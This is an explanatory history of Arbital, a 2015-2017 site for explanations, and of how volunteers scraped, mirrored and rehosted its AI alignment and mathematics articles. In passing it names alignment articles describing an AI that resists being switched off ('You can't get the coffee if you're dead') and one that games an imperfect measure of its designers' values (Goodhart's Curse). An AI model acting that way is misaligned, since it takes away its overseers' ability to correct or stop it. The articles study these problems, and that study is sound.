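# How Arbital's AI alignment articles were preserved and rehosted

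## What Arbital was and why it stopped

Arbital was a website for explanations, at arbital.com, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote about mathematics and AI alignment between 2015 and 2017. Arbital's *By Likes*, a list of the site's pages, includes Yudkowsky's description of AI alignment as the problem of how to build AI that people would be wise to switch on. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with that problem. He and the programmer Alexei Andreev hoped that Arbital would become the next Wikipedia. Andreev gave up the project at the end of 2017, and the site deteriorated. Since February 2025, the public articles have also been hosted on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI.

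### The company, 2014 to 2017

Most of what outsiders know about the company comes from *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018), which appeared on LessWrong on 30 January 2018. Andreev wrote it largely from memory and warned that his dates were fuzzy, but Yudkowsky and two former colleagues reviewed the text before it appeared.

Yudkowsky first brought Andreev the idea around the summer of 2014. Andreev thought it was some kind of software for mapping knowledge, looked into earlier attempts, found "a huge graveyard of projects" and declined. He changed his mind in January 2015, after failing to find a startup idea of his own. He reasoned that, at worst, he would build a tool that only Yudkowsky found useful. Yudkowsky supplied the vision and the design, and Andreev wrote all the code. By that summer, they planned to tackle five problems, roughly in this order: explanations, debate, notifications,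 ratings, and karma (a score of each user's standing). Yudkowsky described the whole plan in a 55-page document, which was still unpublished when Andreev wrote his account.

They most wanted to explain AI safety. Arbital announced its first working version, after almost a year of development, in *Now I am become Life, the protector of worlds*. In that post, Andreev described the first users as mostly AI safety researchers from places such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. But he later recalled that, apart from Yudkowsky, people at MIRI took up the site slowly, and only many months after the launch.

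In April 2016 two more programmers, Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar, joined, and the team turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics because it feared that a site about AI safety, written mostly by one man, would never be widely used or accepted. To show what the software could do, Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and Soares wrote one to logarithms. At its height the site had about a dozen regular writers, who each added a few pages a week. Andreev estimated that roughly 50 to 200 people read it each day, most of them redirected from an older guide to Bayes' theorem that Yudkowsky had written elsewhere. In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom, by Andreev's account, were betting on Yudkowsky.

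The mathematics project ran short of writers. Everyone the team asked wanted to read such explanations, but almost nobody wanted to write them. Qiaochu Yuan, whom the team had approached for articles, explained why in a reply to the postmortem. On Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, he could answer a particular person and be thanked, whereas an Arbital article had an abstract audience and relied on other people's explanations that he had not checked. There was also friction within the team because the programmers depended on Yudkowsky to decide what to build and how, but he was often out of the office and they could not predict what he would want next. Around the time of the fundraising, they began making those decisions themselves.

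Late in 2016 the team moved from explanation to discussion. Bloggers would post on Arbital and mark their main assertions as claims, on which readers could record a probability or a degree of agreement. LessWrong was then in decline, and the team saw an opportunity. In *Arbital as single conversational locus*, Andreev and his colleague Eric Bruylant, writing as alexei and Eric B (2016), guessed that LessWrong would eventually become an archive and Arbital its official replacement, and offered to help move the content. In a further announcement, Arbital's team said it would support such a move by "importing the archives", but eight years later LessWrong imported Arbital's content instead.

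Andreev burned out at the start of 2017 and took a month off. He came back convinced that people would not put serious work into better online debate, and that the company should instead build a better tool for something they already did, blogging. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with the existing plan, and eventually left. Andreev went on alone with Arbital 2.0, which he later described as Tumblr for mathematicians. He wrote to more than a hundred mathematics bloggers, got quite a few enthusiastic replies, and estimated that the software was about 70% finished. From the summer he found he could not work on it, and by the end of the year he had stopped.

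The reason Arbital failed is still debatable. Andreev argued that people like the idea of good explanations and debates but expect somebody else to write them. In the replies to *Arbital postmortem*, Yudkowsky objected that the team never built the incentives for writers that his design included, and that he had never predicted a large following for the versions that launched. An early administrator of the Czech Wikipedia believed the team had given too little thought to what keeps volunteers editing. Others complained about access. Visitors to a blog page could only propose comments for its owner to approve, and Andreev conceded in *What's up with Arbital?*, a 2017 status post, that the team had probably made a mistake about openness. His own explanation has some support, since the team approached people who already spent much of their time writing and still got little from them. But the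 site was half-closed and lacked the incentives, so its failure is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's intended design.

### The articles and their authors

In *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* (2025), the LessWrong team dates the writing to about 2015 to 2017 and says most of it is about either alignment or mathematics. In a companion announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team estimated that Yudkowsky alone wrote roughly a quarter of a million words, mostly on alignment-related subjects. The team did not explain how it counted, so the figure only indicates scale, equivalent to two or three ordinary books.

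Each of Yudkowsky's articles explains one concept. "Orthogonality Thesis" sets out the view that an agent of any intelligence can have any goal. "Corrigibility" concerns an AI that lets its developers correct it when they have given it the wrong values. "Nearest unblocked strategy" describes how a goal-seeking machine, forbidden one way of reaching its goal, takes the next best way that its designers didn't think to forbid. Yudkowsky was still adding to this material in 2017, after the company had turned away from it. According to Andreev, he relied heavily on features that only Arbital had.

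*Paul Christiano's AI control blog* (Christiano, 2016), a heading on Arbital with some forty pages under it, named his blog on Medium as the original source. Soares also reposted material from his own blog. Because those pieces had originals elsewhere, the loss of Arbital threatened them less than it threatened what Yudkowsky wrote on the site itself. More people contributed to the mathematics: Patrick Stevens on group theory, Adele Lopez on geometric algebra, Kevin Clancy on order theory, and Jessica Taylor on convex functions.

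Few people seem to have found the alignment articles at the time. One reader of the postmortem searched Google for links to Arbital from LessWrong, excluding LessWrong's wiki, and found none, though another replied that one of his own posts contained a link. The text's Creative Commons licence (CC BY-SA) favoured its survival, because anyone may republish it if they credit the source and keep the same licence.

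### The parts of a page

Anyone who copies an Arbital article has to deal with its address as well as its text. Each page had a readable name, called an alias, and a short code, called an ID. *Creating a /learn/ link* (Andreev, 2016) gives the example of Bayes' rule, whose alias was bayes_rule and whose ID was 1lz. According to Arbital's help page on the subject, authors could change a page's alias, but its ID was permanent, and either could appear in a web address. Links from other sites might therefore use either form.

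When an author saved a page, Arbital's software replaced every alias in its links with the matching ID, and it turned the IDs back into aliases when somebody opened the page for editing. According to Arbital's guide for editors, this let authors rename a page without having to repair the links on every other page. But anyone who copies the stored text needs a list that matches IDs to pages to work out where the links go. In the stored version of one introductory article, for example, the link to Arbital's own page contains only the target 58p.

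Many subjects had several pages, shown to readers as a row of tabs that Arbital called lenses. In *Arbital features*, Andreev (2015) gave the example of the derivative, where the primary page might use limits and formal notation while a lens explained the same idea with tangents and plenty of pictures. Each lens was a full page with its own ID, and an address could hold two codes, one for the subject and one for the tab to open. Arbital advised authors to write a lens for a different audience or to replace a page beyond repair, but never merely to disagree with a page's conclusions. Someone who copied only the primary pages would lose these alternative versions, which were sometimes the ones a beginner could follow.

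When a reader held the pointer over a link, a small box showed a summary of the linked page. By default this was the page's first paragraph, but authors could write one or more summaries separate from the article body. Links to pages that nobody had written yet appeared in red. These redlinks marked concepts that still needed an explanation, and Arbital's guide for authors recommended filling one in as the easiest way to contribute.

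Arbital linked its pages through prerequisites, which it called requisites. An author recorded which concepts a page required and which it taught, and readers could mark the ones they already understood. The software used these records to generate reading paths. For example, a reader who asked for integrals and did not know derivatives would get a page on derivatives first. According to Arbital's help page on paths, the software listed the concepts the reader wanted to learn and removed those the reader already knew. For each remaining concept, it searched for a page that taught it, using a scoring function that ranked pages with fewer requirements higher, other things being equal. It then repeated the search for the requirements of the chosen pages. Finally, it flattened the resulting tree into a sequence in which every concept came before the pages that needed it. If two pages required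 each other, it broke the cycle arbitrarily.

The software therefore worked out each path for one reader, so there was no finished document to copy. One can save a particular path, or the relationships Arbital used to compute it, but generating new paths requires a working program. In 2018, when somebody asked which features LessWrong might adopt, Andreev said he most missed the hover summaries and the claims. He thought nearly everything on Arbital would transfer separately except the system that assembled sequences from requisites.

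The remaining parts were readers' comments, votes and likes. Comments were either top-level remarks or replies to those remarks, and a reader could attach a comment to a selected passage, without which it made little sense. Readers voted on claims by giving a probability for a proposition, such as "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer", or a degree of approval for a proposal, such as that countries with unstable currencies should switch to Bitcoin. Anyone could hover over a cluster of votes to see who had cast them. A like meant that the reader thought the page did its job well, whether or not they agreed with it. Likes were also public, and they raised a page in search results and earned its author karma.

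### How the software produced a page

The original Arbital had a server written in Go, a MySQL database, and an interface that ran in the reader's browser, built with the Angular 1.0 framework. Authors wrote their articles in Markdown, a plain-text notation that uses symbols to mark links, headings and emphasis, with extensions that Arbital had added. The database stored this text but not the page readers saw, with its tabs, coloured links and typeset formulas.

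The reader's browser assembled that page. It first loaded a nearly empty frame and the Angular program, which then requested the article's data from the server and built the visible page from the Markdown and the records of lenses, links and votes. Authors wrote no code for individual pages; Arbital's longer introduction explained that everything came from their Markdown and the network of requisites. Some text was conditional, so two readers with different backgrounds could see different versions of one article. A visitor in 2017 described seeing a navigation bar over a blank page for about ten seconds, then an empty rectangle while the browser stopped responding for perhaps ten more, and then the article.

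This arrangement complicates copying. A program that saves only what the server first sends gets the frame without the article. One that saves the data gets the article in raw Markdown, full of ID codes, and somebody must then write new software to display it. A program that waits for the browser to finish gets a readable page, but only as one visitor would have seen it.

A scrape is a copy of a site's pages or data, made by a program that downloads them one after another. A mirror is a copy of a site that readers can visit at another address, and a static mirror consists of finished files, with no database or login. Link rot happens when a web link fails because the page has disappeared, moved or stopped loading.

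### The planned handover to MIRI

In January 2018 Andreev wrote that he was shutting the company down and that all its software and intellectual property would go to MIRI. The year before, he had told readers that MIRI would probably adopt Arbital for its own use if the venture failed. Several people, including one of the investors, wanted him to release the code as open source. He had declined in 2017 because Arbital 2.0 was too similar to the old platform, but now that the company was closing, he thought a release was likely. One reader, who wanted a private copy of the software for writing about charitable donations, offered to contribute documentation and setup scripts as soon as the code was released.

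## The original site after 2017

Arbital.com stayed online for about seven years after Andreev stopped working on it. In *What's up with Arbital?*, he wrote that it was "pretty certain that the platform is not going away" because Yudkowsky was still writing there. A website can keep running without a programmer as long as it has a server, a working database, a domain name, and somebody to pay for them. But once the programmers had left, any new fault was likely to remain until somebody with access repaired it.

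### From slow to barely usable

The site was already slow when it still had a developer. In 2017 Andreev told readers that pages might take up to 30 seconds to load, and he warned a prospective contributor that the list of mathematics articles would take a long time to load. One reader could not think of any successful website that was so slow. Another could not open an account, though Andreev replied that registration was working at that moment. In the replies to *Arbital postmortem*, a reader who recommended the alignment articles noted that their index page loaded slowly. Index pages were the obvious alternative for anyone who could not find an article by searching.

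In 2019 a LessWrong user called emmab described the site as "unusably slow and hard to search", so emmab downloaded the articles to read them elsewhere. In the same discussion, another reader reported that a dialogue about Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction, produced only an error. Readers could not tell from such an error whether an article was lost or the site was failing to display it. In this case the text was probably still on the server, since emmab's second copy, ready by 28 June 2019, included it.

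In *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the LessWrong team wrote that by February 2025 nobody could register a new account or log in to an existing one, and that the site loaded slowly "when it loaded at all". The team said visitors might have noticed these problems over "the last few years", but did not say when each one began. Logins must have worked in 2017, when Yudkowsky was still adding articles, so they failed sometime between then and February 2025.

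Arbital became read-only in practice once users could no longer log in. Authors could not correct their articles, and nobody could fill in a redlink, post a comment or vote on a claim. Some people may also have lost access to their own writing in Arbital's private areas, each of which had its own address.

In its announcement, the LessWrong team listed the missing logins among the signs that Arbital was "on its last legs", which suggests a breakdown. Wiki owners sometimes disable editing on purpose, to stop spam or to keep the text fixed while they copy it, but they usually put up a notice. The announcement does not rule out that somebody turned off registration deliberately and never turned it back on.

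### The broken search and Habryka's comment

In 2024 Oliver Habryka, a member of the LessWrong team, wrote that Arbital was "going through another round of slowly rotting away". Its search had broken, and he said that restrictions in Google App Engine, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's machines, made it very hard to fix. *Proposal* (2024), a reply by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, reproduces the comment. The year comes from the page's web address, which does not give a month, so the comment was written between about two and fourteen months before the import.

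Habryka had worked at Arbital, joining after Andreev went on leave at the start of 2017. His phrase "another round" suggests that the site had declined before and at least partly recovered. If so, somebody was still making occasional repairs between 2018 and the import.

In the same comment, which was mainly about LessWrong's own wiki, Habryka said he was thinking about importing all of Arbital's content into LessWrong. He wanted the forum to have more pages that their authors revise over the years, as Gwern does, alongside posts tied to the day they appeared. He thought an import would be a natural time for a final push towards that. The decay of arbital.com gave him an occasion to do something he already wanted to do, which may help explain why the team did not just patch the old site again.

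Gwern was sceptical of wikis that let each contributor keep a separate version of an article. Gwern argued that these wikis usually have too few editors to sustain several versions, so the versions stagnate and their authors leave, and gave Arbital as one example. Gwern proposed that each page should have one shared entry that anyone could edit, followed by signed entries that only their authors could change. Habryka thought this overlooked the harder problem of how to divide a subject into pages. He suggested that wikis about video games do well because the programmers have already divided the game into levels and enemies, whereas people divide most other subjects in many different ways. Gwern answered that a signed entry would not need a shared entry above it, so contributors could divide a subject however they liked.

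### Why an unmaintained database site decays

The broken search is the only fault at Arbital that somebody close to the site has explained. The LessWrong team did not give a cause for the failed logins or the pages that would not load. The discussion below is partly about Arbital and partly about how similar sites usually fail.

An Arbital article reached the reader only if the hosting platform, the server program, the database and the program in the browser all worked. If any of them failed, the reader might see an error or an empty frame even though the article was intact. When an article is stored as a finished file, the server just finds the file and sends it.

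The hosting platform can change while the site stays the same. A service like App Engine looks after the machines for its customers, but they must use the programming language versions and additional services that it supports. When the platform withdraws one of these, the owner has to change the program. A newer version of the language may then require newer versions of the libraries the program uses, which may require further changes. A developer who works on the site every week can make these changes one at a time, but somebody who returns after five years faces them all at once and may have to complete most of them before repairing the original fault. Habryka blamed App Engine's restrictions for the difficulty with search but did not say which ones, so it is unclear whether Arbital had this particular problem.

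Search can also fail while the articles still open, because it depends on an index, prepared in advance, that lists the pages on which each word occurs, and on the service that holds that index. Publishing the articles as finished files does not fully avoid this problem. *Design graveyard*, a page on Gwern's website, explains that search typically requires a server, because readers would otherwise have to download a large index. A developer could make the index small enough to download, or load a small database program into the browser that fetches only the data it needs. Without such work, a plain copy of Arbital's articles would have no search.

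To support logins, a site must also store accounts and passwords, recognise returning users, and usually send emails to confirm addresses or reset passwords. Many sites use another company for some of this work, and that company may change its rules or close. If one part fails, nobody can log in, although the public articles remain readable. This matches what happened at Arbital, but this is not enough to tell which part failed.

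There is better evidence about the slowness. Andreev recalled in the postmortem that the team had to "continuously optimize things" to keep loading times decent. That work presumably ended when he left. Part of the delay came from the browser assembling each page, and a faster server would not have fixed that part. Many hosting platforms also shut down a program when nobody is using it, so the next visitor has to wait for it to restart. This may have slowed Arbital, which had few readers, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

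The software was also hard for a newcomer to take over. In 2017 Andreev called its technology "somewhat obsolete" and said the code had accumulated many unnecessary features. He also regretted choosing Google's Material UI, a set of ready-made buttons and menus, which turned out to be too heavy. In the replies to the postmortem, he estimated that a specification complete enough to rebuild the existing product would run to about 200 pages. The system of requisites alone had many special cases. Anyone trying to repair the site would have had to learn much of this first, for a small readership and with no company to pay for the work.

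Static files still need a host and a domain name, and they disappear if nobody pays for those. But they are easier to rescue, because anyone can move them to another server without understanding how their author produced them. Moving the whole of Arbital required its program, database and settings, and a platform that could still run the old code.

### The refused data dump

The easiest way to preserve Arbital would have been a data dump, a file containing everything in the database. Patrick Stevens, who had written many of the mathematics articles, said in a 2019 reply to emmab that he had asked for one about a year earlier and that "they said it was Too Difficult". He had not scraped the site himself, and he thanked emmab for doing something about it.

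By his account, Stevens made the request around mid-2018, some months after Andreev announced that the company was closing. He did not say whom he had asked, so "they" could mean Andreev, somebody at MIRI or another former member of the team. He described the exchange from memory in a single sentence and did not give the other side's reasons.

The articles' licence already allowed anyone to republish them, so copyright was probably not the obstacle. The public text was also accessible, since emmab later obtained it through the website. A MySQL database is easy to export, but deciding what to leave out may have been harder. A complete export would normally include email addresses, unpublished drafts and private pages along with the articles, and somebody who knew the database would have had to separate them. With no staff left, even a few days of this work might have seemed too much. This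 would explain the answer Stevens received, but it is only a guess.

Because of the refusal, volunteers had to download the articles through a website that was already struggling. A dump made in 2018 could have included the edit history and the records that connected pages, which visitors saw only in part. In *Arbital Scrape V2*, emmab asked others not to download the pages from arbital.com again without good reason, and disabled the part of the program that did so before sharing it.

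### Who ran the server

It is not clear who renewed the domain and paid for the hosting from 2018 to 2025. The planned handover would have made MIRI the owner, but the hosting account could have stayed in the name of whoever had opened it.

The import announcement is consistent with MIRI having been the owner. The LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move the articles and waited for Yudkowsky's approval before redirecting the old links. The public text was free to reuse, so the team did not need MIRI's permission to copy it, but it may have needed MIRI for access to the database or control of the domain.

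Some evidence also suggests that the LessWrong team was helping to maintain the site before the import. Habryka knew in 2024 why the search was hard to fix, which suggests that he or a colleague had looked into it. The team later wrote that it had moved the content "rather than try to keep it afloat", which suggests that continued maintenance had been an option. In Gwern's copy of Habryka's comment, the word "Arbital" links to arbital.lesswrong.com, an address that only somebody in control of LessWrong's domain could have set up. This last clue is weak, because Gwern may have updated the link after the import, and the address doesn't show who pays for the server.

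Most likely, MIRI held the rights and people at LessWrong did at least some of the technical work towards the end. This evidence doesn't show who paid, or who was responsible for the site in the first years after the company closed.

### What became of the code

Andreev thought Arbital's code would probably become open source, but it is unclear whether anyone ever released it. The LessWrong team's announcement does not mention a public version, and it describes lenses, likes and summaries as features the team built into LessWrong's own software. A public GitHub repository called arbital-scrape contains emmab's program for copying the articles, not the software that ran Arbital.

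Without the database, a code release would have let people run only an empty Arbital. A volunteer with both the code and the data dump could have tried to start a second working site, but would have had to deal with the code's ageing components.

Readers disagreed about how valuable the software was. One person who replied to the postmortem thought much of Arbital's value was in the software, and compared it to MediaWiki, the program that runs Wikipedia, which would remain important even if Wikipedia disappeared. A reader of emmab's first post guessed that Arbital's special features had never made the articles more than about 30% more valuable than an ordinary format would have. Neither had measured this, and the software's value probably varies by article, since a self-contained essay loses less as plain text than a page built around requisites and lenses.

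## Copies made by volunteers from 2019

The first volunteer copy of Arbital came out in June 2019, about a year and a half after Andreev stopped work on the site. The LessWrong user emmab, whose GitHub account is in the name of Emma Borhanian, scraped the articles and shared the files. By the end of that month, people could also read Arbital on a static mirror at obormot.net and in a viewer on GreaterWrong, an independently maintained site for browsing LessWrong. The mirror and the viewer probably both derive from emmab's download, so they would lack any article it missed. The three copies differ mainly in how they turn the stored data into pages.

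### The first scrape

According to GreaterWrong's archive of LessWrong posts, emmab first announced the copy on 6 June 2019. It consisted of plain HTML, so a reader could download the whole set and open any page in a browser without a server. Each page still needed a script called MathJax to display formulas, which Arbital's authors wrote in LaTeX, a notation that represents mathematical symbols as typed commands.

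emmab put the files on Google Drive and on GitHub's hosting service for web pages. Some of the people who replied had apparently never used Arbital. One asked what the site was. Another looked through the copy and came back to report "a lot of good stuff" that they had not known about. So the copy brought the articles some new readers, as well as saving them for the old ones.

Another commenter was already working on something similar, so emmab decided to hold back the program until it was clear which was better. The other project may have been the GreaterWrong viewer, which opened three weeks later, but nobody in the discussion confirmed this.

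### The missing dialogue

The first copy lacked an important page, the dialogue about Solomonoff induction. This method predicts what comes next by considering every computer program that could have produced the data so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. Nobody can run it, because it needs infinite computing power. *Solomonoff induction* (Yudkowsky, 2015) covers the subject in two paragraphs. The dialogue was a lens on that page, meant for readers who did not know the subject but could follow some mathematics.

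The dialogue can still be read in GreaterWrong's copy of Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*. In it, a sceptical computer scientist called Ashley questions an enthusiast called Blaine. Blaine starts with Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in the 1830s that no machine could play chess, and then Claude Shannon, who described in 1950 how a machine with unlimited computing power could play it perfectly. Shannon's method was useless in practice, but he understood the problem, as Poe had not. Blaine thinks Solomonoff did the same for prediction. The dialogue was later republished on LessWrong as Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), with a listed reading time of 65 minutes. A copy that had the main page without this lens therefore had a short summary and almost none of the explanation.

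It is unclear why the scrape missed the dialogue. Its address was the main page's address followed by a question mark and the code 1hh. Scraping programs often ignore everything after a question mark to avoid downloading the same page repeatedly, and such a program would have treated the dialogue as a second copy of the main page. But the reader who reported the gap also got an error when trying the address on arbital.com, so it is just as possible that emmab's program requested the dialogue and the server failed to send it.

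The problem came up in two more comments, one of them reminding emmab that the dialogue was still missing. On 28 June the reader who had first reported the gap noted that the new version of the scrape contained the dialogue. The gap was found because somebody remembered the dialogue and looked for it, so an obscure page on group theory could have disappeared without anyone noticing.

### The second scrape

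The second version followed on 25 June, according to the date in GreaterWrong's archive. It added missing pages, links between the articles, better formatting of links and formulas, and the program's source code and change history. A few interactive demonstrations also worked, which required more than plain HTML.

The program first downloads the data for each page from arbital.com as JSON, a text format that stores information in labelled fields. It then builds the HTML pages from the saved JSON. emmab included the raw JSON in the download along with the finished pages, so anyone who finds a mistake in the pages can correct the program and build them again, even if arbital.com no longer exists.

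To turn Arbital's ID codes into links between saved pages, the program had to match each code to a downloaded file and write that file's location into the page. Without this step, readers would have had to open each article separately instead of following links between them.

The person who ran the obormot.net mirror replaced the first version with the second and reported that the formulas now worked. Both versions used MathJax, so the fault in the first was probably in the text that the program passed to MathJax. A typical cause is the underscore, which can mark emphasis in Markdown but marks a subscript in LaTeX. A converter that processes emphasis first will damage the formula. There is no record of whether this was emmab's problem.

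Besides switching off the program's downloading, emmab at first kept the source code off GitHub to discourage further scrapes of arbital.com, and put it only in the downloadable archive. Some readers voted down the comment explaining this, and emmab offered to reconsider. The caution was reasonable, since another scrape would have added load to a slow server and produced nearly the same files. With downloading off, the copies would stay as they were in June 2019 unless somebody deliberately switched it back on.

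Both announcements now link to the same Google Drive address, so the link in the older post probably leads to the newer files. The second post also links to a copy on MEGA, another file-sharing service. The articles could then be recovered from Google Drive, MEGA, GitHub and the mirror, as well as from the computers of anyone who had downloaded them.

### The licences of the program and the articles

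When a reader asked about a licence for the source code, emmab released it under both the MIT licence and the Unlicense. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell a program if they keep the copyright notice. Under the Unlicense, the author gives up all rights to the program, as far as the law permits. Neither licence covers the articles, which emmab did not write.

Arbital's text is licensed under CC BY-SA, which lets volunteers correct, translate or reformat an article if they give credit and let others do the same with the result. The obormot.net mirror gives most of the required credit by printing the author's name and the original address above the text.

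This licence seems to be why emmab felt able to put the source code on GitHub, uploading it "now that I know arbital's license". A licence on the articles would not normally affect a separate program, so the upload may have included the saved articles too. emmab had not known the licence earlier, although Arbital had a help page about it. The page was easy to miss because the site was so slow and hard to search.

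The same list of help pages includes one called "Arbital archive", described as "An archive of all public content on Arbital!" If it ever offered a working download, volunteers would have had little reason to scrape the site. Patrick Stevens asked for a data dump around 2018 and was refused, which suggests that no usable archive existed by then.

### The mirror at obormot.net

The mirror puts emmab's files on a website so people can read them without downloading anything. Said Achmiz, one of the two maintainers of GreaterWrong, probably hosted it. A commenter on emmab's first post remembered that "Said" had been interested in hosting a static version of Arbital. GreaterWrong also keeps its list of known faults on a site called OborWiki.

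A typical page on the mirror begins with the title, the original arbital.com address, the author and two dates. The page on Solomonoff induction, for instance, shows that Yudkowsky wrote it on 5 August 2015 and that it was last updated on 30 December 2015. These details help readers cite an article or trace the development of an idea. Readers can also use the original address to check that an old link pointed to the same page.

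Readers' comments follow the article. Under Yudkowsky's page, M Yass asks whether there is any evidence that simplicity is the right basis for prediction, taking simplicity to mean the memory a program uses. Gurkenglas answers that the method weighs each program by its length, regardless of how much memory it needs to run. M Yass admits to having picked up a misconception about the subject before and thinks other learners will too, so the exchange adds something the article lacks. The article ends with the heading "Additional reading:" and nothing under it, so readers of the mirror find no pointer there to the 65-minute dialogue. Arbital's software may have filled in that list when somebody opened the page.

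Readers would have to find the dialogue in one of the mirror's indexes. It is listed in both the index by likes and the index by editor. Popular pages appear several times in each. The simplest explanation is that the first index groups pages by the person who liked them and the second by the person who edited them, so a page liked by three people has three entries in the first. If that is right, the indexes preserve some information about who read and worked on each page, although the mirror has no edit history.

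The indexes also show that emmab did little to filter the material. The articles include a practice page whose description ends in random letters, notes from one of Yudkowsky's office hours in April 2016, and his list of the features he most wanted. A reader looking for an introduction to AI alignment has to pick it out from pages like these, but a historian of the site may find the working notes more valuable than another copy of a well-known essay.

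### Markup that the conversion left behind

Arbital added its own notation to Markdown, and emmab's program did not convert all of it. Any notation the program had no rule for appeared unchanged in the finished page. A good example is Arbital's page "Arbital's next pillar: Discussion", in which Eric Bruylant set out the team's plans for online debate.

Near the top of the page, the mirror shows "[toc:]", the instruction to insert a table of contents, instead of the table itself. A little further on, a sentence about the community's interest in better discussion is interrupted by "%%note:" and a list of blog posts, which ends with another pair of percent signs. Bruylant wrote these notes to work like footnotes, outside the main text, but on the mirror they appear within it. In one sentence about good habits of debate, the note is longer than the list items on either side of it, so the reader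 has to find the closing percent signs to see where the list continues.

Another command, "%%hidden", put text behind a button. Bruylant used it for four headed sections detailing the plan, so that visitors could skip to what the team would do next. The mirror prints all four in full, along with the command's opening and closing marks. The closing mark comes so many paragraphs after the opening one that most readers will have forgotten what it closes. One small advantage is that a search of the page will find words that Arbital would have kept behind the button.

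The page also contains "[arbital_claim claims]", which the program failed to convert into a link. The first part is the alias of the target page, and the second is the word that readers should see. Arbital replaced aliases with ID codes when an author saved a page, so the remaining alias probably had no matching page. If so, this was a redlink inviting readers to write the missing article, but the mirror shows only the raw markup.

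None of these faults removes any of Bruylant's words. The damage is worse in the index by editor. The description of a post called "Principia Qualia" introduces the claims the post discusses but then lists only three codes, starting with "[claim([6xd])]", so the reader can't tell what the claims were. Many descriptions of mathematical pages show LaTeX commands between dollar signs, which only people who know the notation can read.

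The faults matter more on pages that use more of the special notation. Yudkowsky's page on Solomonoff induction has none left in its text and reads like an ordinary web page. The faults can be repaired because the JSON still contains the original notation. A volunteer could add rules for notes, hidden text and tables of contents to emmab's program and rebuild the pages.

One phrase of Bruylant's original wording survives on the same page only in a comment by Eric Rogstad, who suggested changing "has some resistance to Eternal September" to "is resistant to Eternal September". Eternal September is the decline of a forum when newcomers arrive faster than they can learn its habits. The article on the mirror already has Rogstad's wording, so somebody evidently accepted the correction.

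### The GreaterWrong viewer

The GreaterWrong viewer shows Arbital's articles through a newer interface. The user clone of saturn announced it in a LessWrong post, which GreaterWrong's archive dates to the morning of 28 June 2019, three days after emmab's second version. Bloom writes in *GreaterWrong Meta* that clone of saturn and Said Achmiz maintain GreaterWrong independently of the LessWrong team. According to *An alternative way to browse LessWrong 2.0*, GreaterWrong's original announcement, Achmiz designed the visual themes and wrote much of the code that runs in the browser.

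GreaterWrong requests LessWrong's own posts through LessWrong's API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. The API could not have supplied Arbital's articles in 2019, because LessWrong did not have them yet. The viewer's data most likely came from emmab's second scrape, since readers could see the new version of the scrape on GreaterWrong, according to the note about the missing dialogue. The viewer's speed shows at least that it does not fetch pages from arbital.com as readers open them. In the replies to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, a reader called the viewer "highly useful" and said it had none of the original site's loading problems.

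If this is correct, all three copies depend on a single download, and the same person probably helps to run two of them. Keeping the files in several places protects them if one host fails, but it can't restore anything that emmab's program failed to collect.

GreaterWrong's stated aims are speed and usability. Readers can choose among nine themes, change the width of the text, and do most things from the keyboard. The most helpful addition for Arbital's articles is probably the "explore" page, which arranges them in a tree. Each entry in the tree for *AI alignment* has a title and usually a one-line description. The shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI that lets people switch it off, appears under "Corrigibility". Below it is "You can't get the coffee if you're dead", which explains why even a machine that only fetches coffee might resist being switched off. The mirror's indexes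 list the same articles but don't show that they belong together.

The tree comes from Arbital's records of parent and child pages. A page could have several parents, so some entries appear more than once. "Unforeseen maximum", about an AI that achieves its goal in a way nobody wanted, appears at least three times, each time with its child page below it. The repetition makes the tree long, but readers can reach the article from any of its subjects. The tree does not show the order in which to learn the material, which Arbital's requisites provided.

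The viewer has no tabs for switching between lenses and does not show claims. A member of the LessWrong team mentioned both in the replies to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, along with "tons of other small UI things" that the team had worked hard to import. The same person was still glad to have had the viewer and called it "a really good resource for linking to". One reason may be that the address of a page such as the Solomonoff dialogue keeps Arbital's codes, so somebody with a dead link to it needs to change only the name of the site.

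The tree lists lenses as separate pages, which partly makes up for the missing tabs. For example, the Solomonoff dialogue appears directly below the short article it belongs to, with a description that recommends it to beginners. But a reader who reaches the short article from a search engine will not see that a longer version exists.

The viewer also handles Arbital's text better than the mirror does in some places. For example, it removes the asterisks that the mirror's index prints around the word "really" in one description. But its automatic typography can also cause errors. The description of "Goodhart's Curse" concerns an AI that pursues U, an imperfect measure of the true values V, and so ends up seeking cases where U minus V is high. The viewer prints a long dash between the two letters where there should be a minus sign. It also replaces spaced hyphens with dashes elsewhere, so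 the same rule probably caused this error.

### How much the special features were worth

One reader guessed that Arbital's features had added no more than about 30% to the value of its articles, and thought that emmab's copy fitted this view. The later history of the copies gives it some support. In discussions of the copies, people were grateful for plain pages, and nobody refused to read the articles because the features were missing. For more than five years, people could link to a viewer without tabs or claims.

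But these readers were comparing a fast plain-text copy with a site that barely loaded and whose features did not work. They might have preferred Arbital if it had loaded quickly. The people who had benefited most from its features, such as beginners on a reading path, were also unlikely to be reading a LessWrong post about a scrape.

The estimate also leaves out any effect the software had on how the articles were written. Yudkowsky relied heavily on those features, and could write a short page on one concept because a link and its hover summary explained the others. If the software encouraged him to write this way, or to write at all, then part of its value is already in the text, and a plain copy keeps it. Comparing an article with and without its features can't measure that part.

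The features also differ in what they need to survive. A lens is an ordinary page, and the GreaterWrong tree shows that a visible link can largely replace a tab. Notes can become footnotes. A claim needs people who can log in and vote. Without them, only a sentence remains, or on the mirror sometimes only a code. New reading paths need a program that tracks what the reader has already learned. So the 30% estimate is plausible for Yudkowsky's longer essays and dialogues, and may even be too high, but it is too low for the claims and probably for the guides that Arbital adapted to each reader.

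The table compares the copies as they stood after June 2019.

| Copy | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| emmab's second scrape | Article text, raw JSON, formulas, links between articles, a few interactive demonstrations, and the program that builds the pages | Edits made after June 2019, voting, new reading paths, and the proper display of some Arbital notation |
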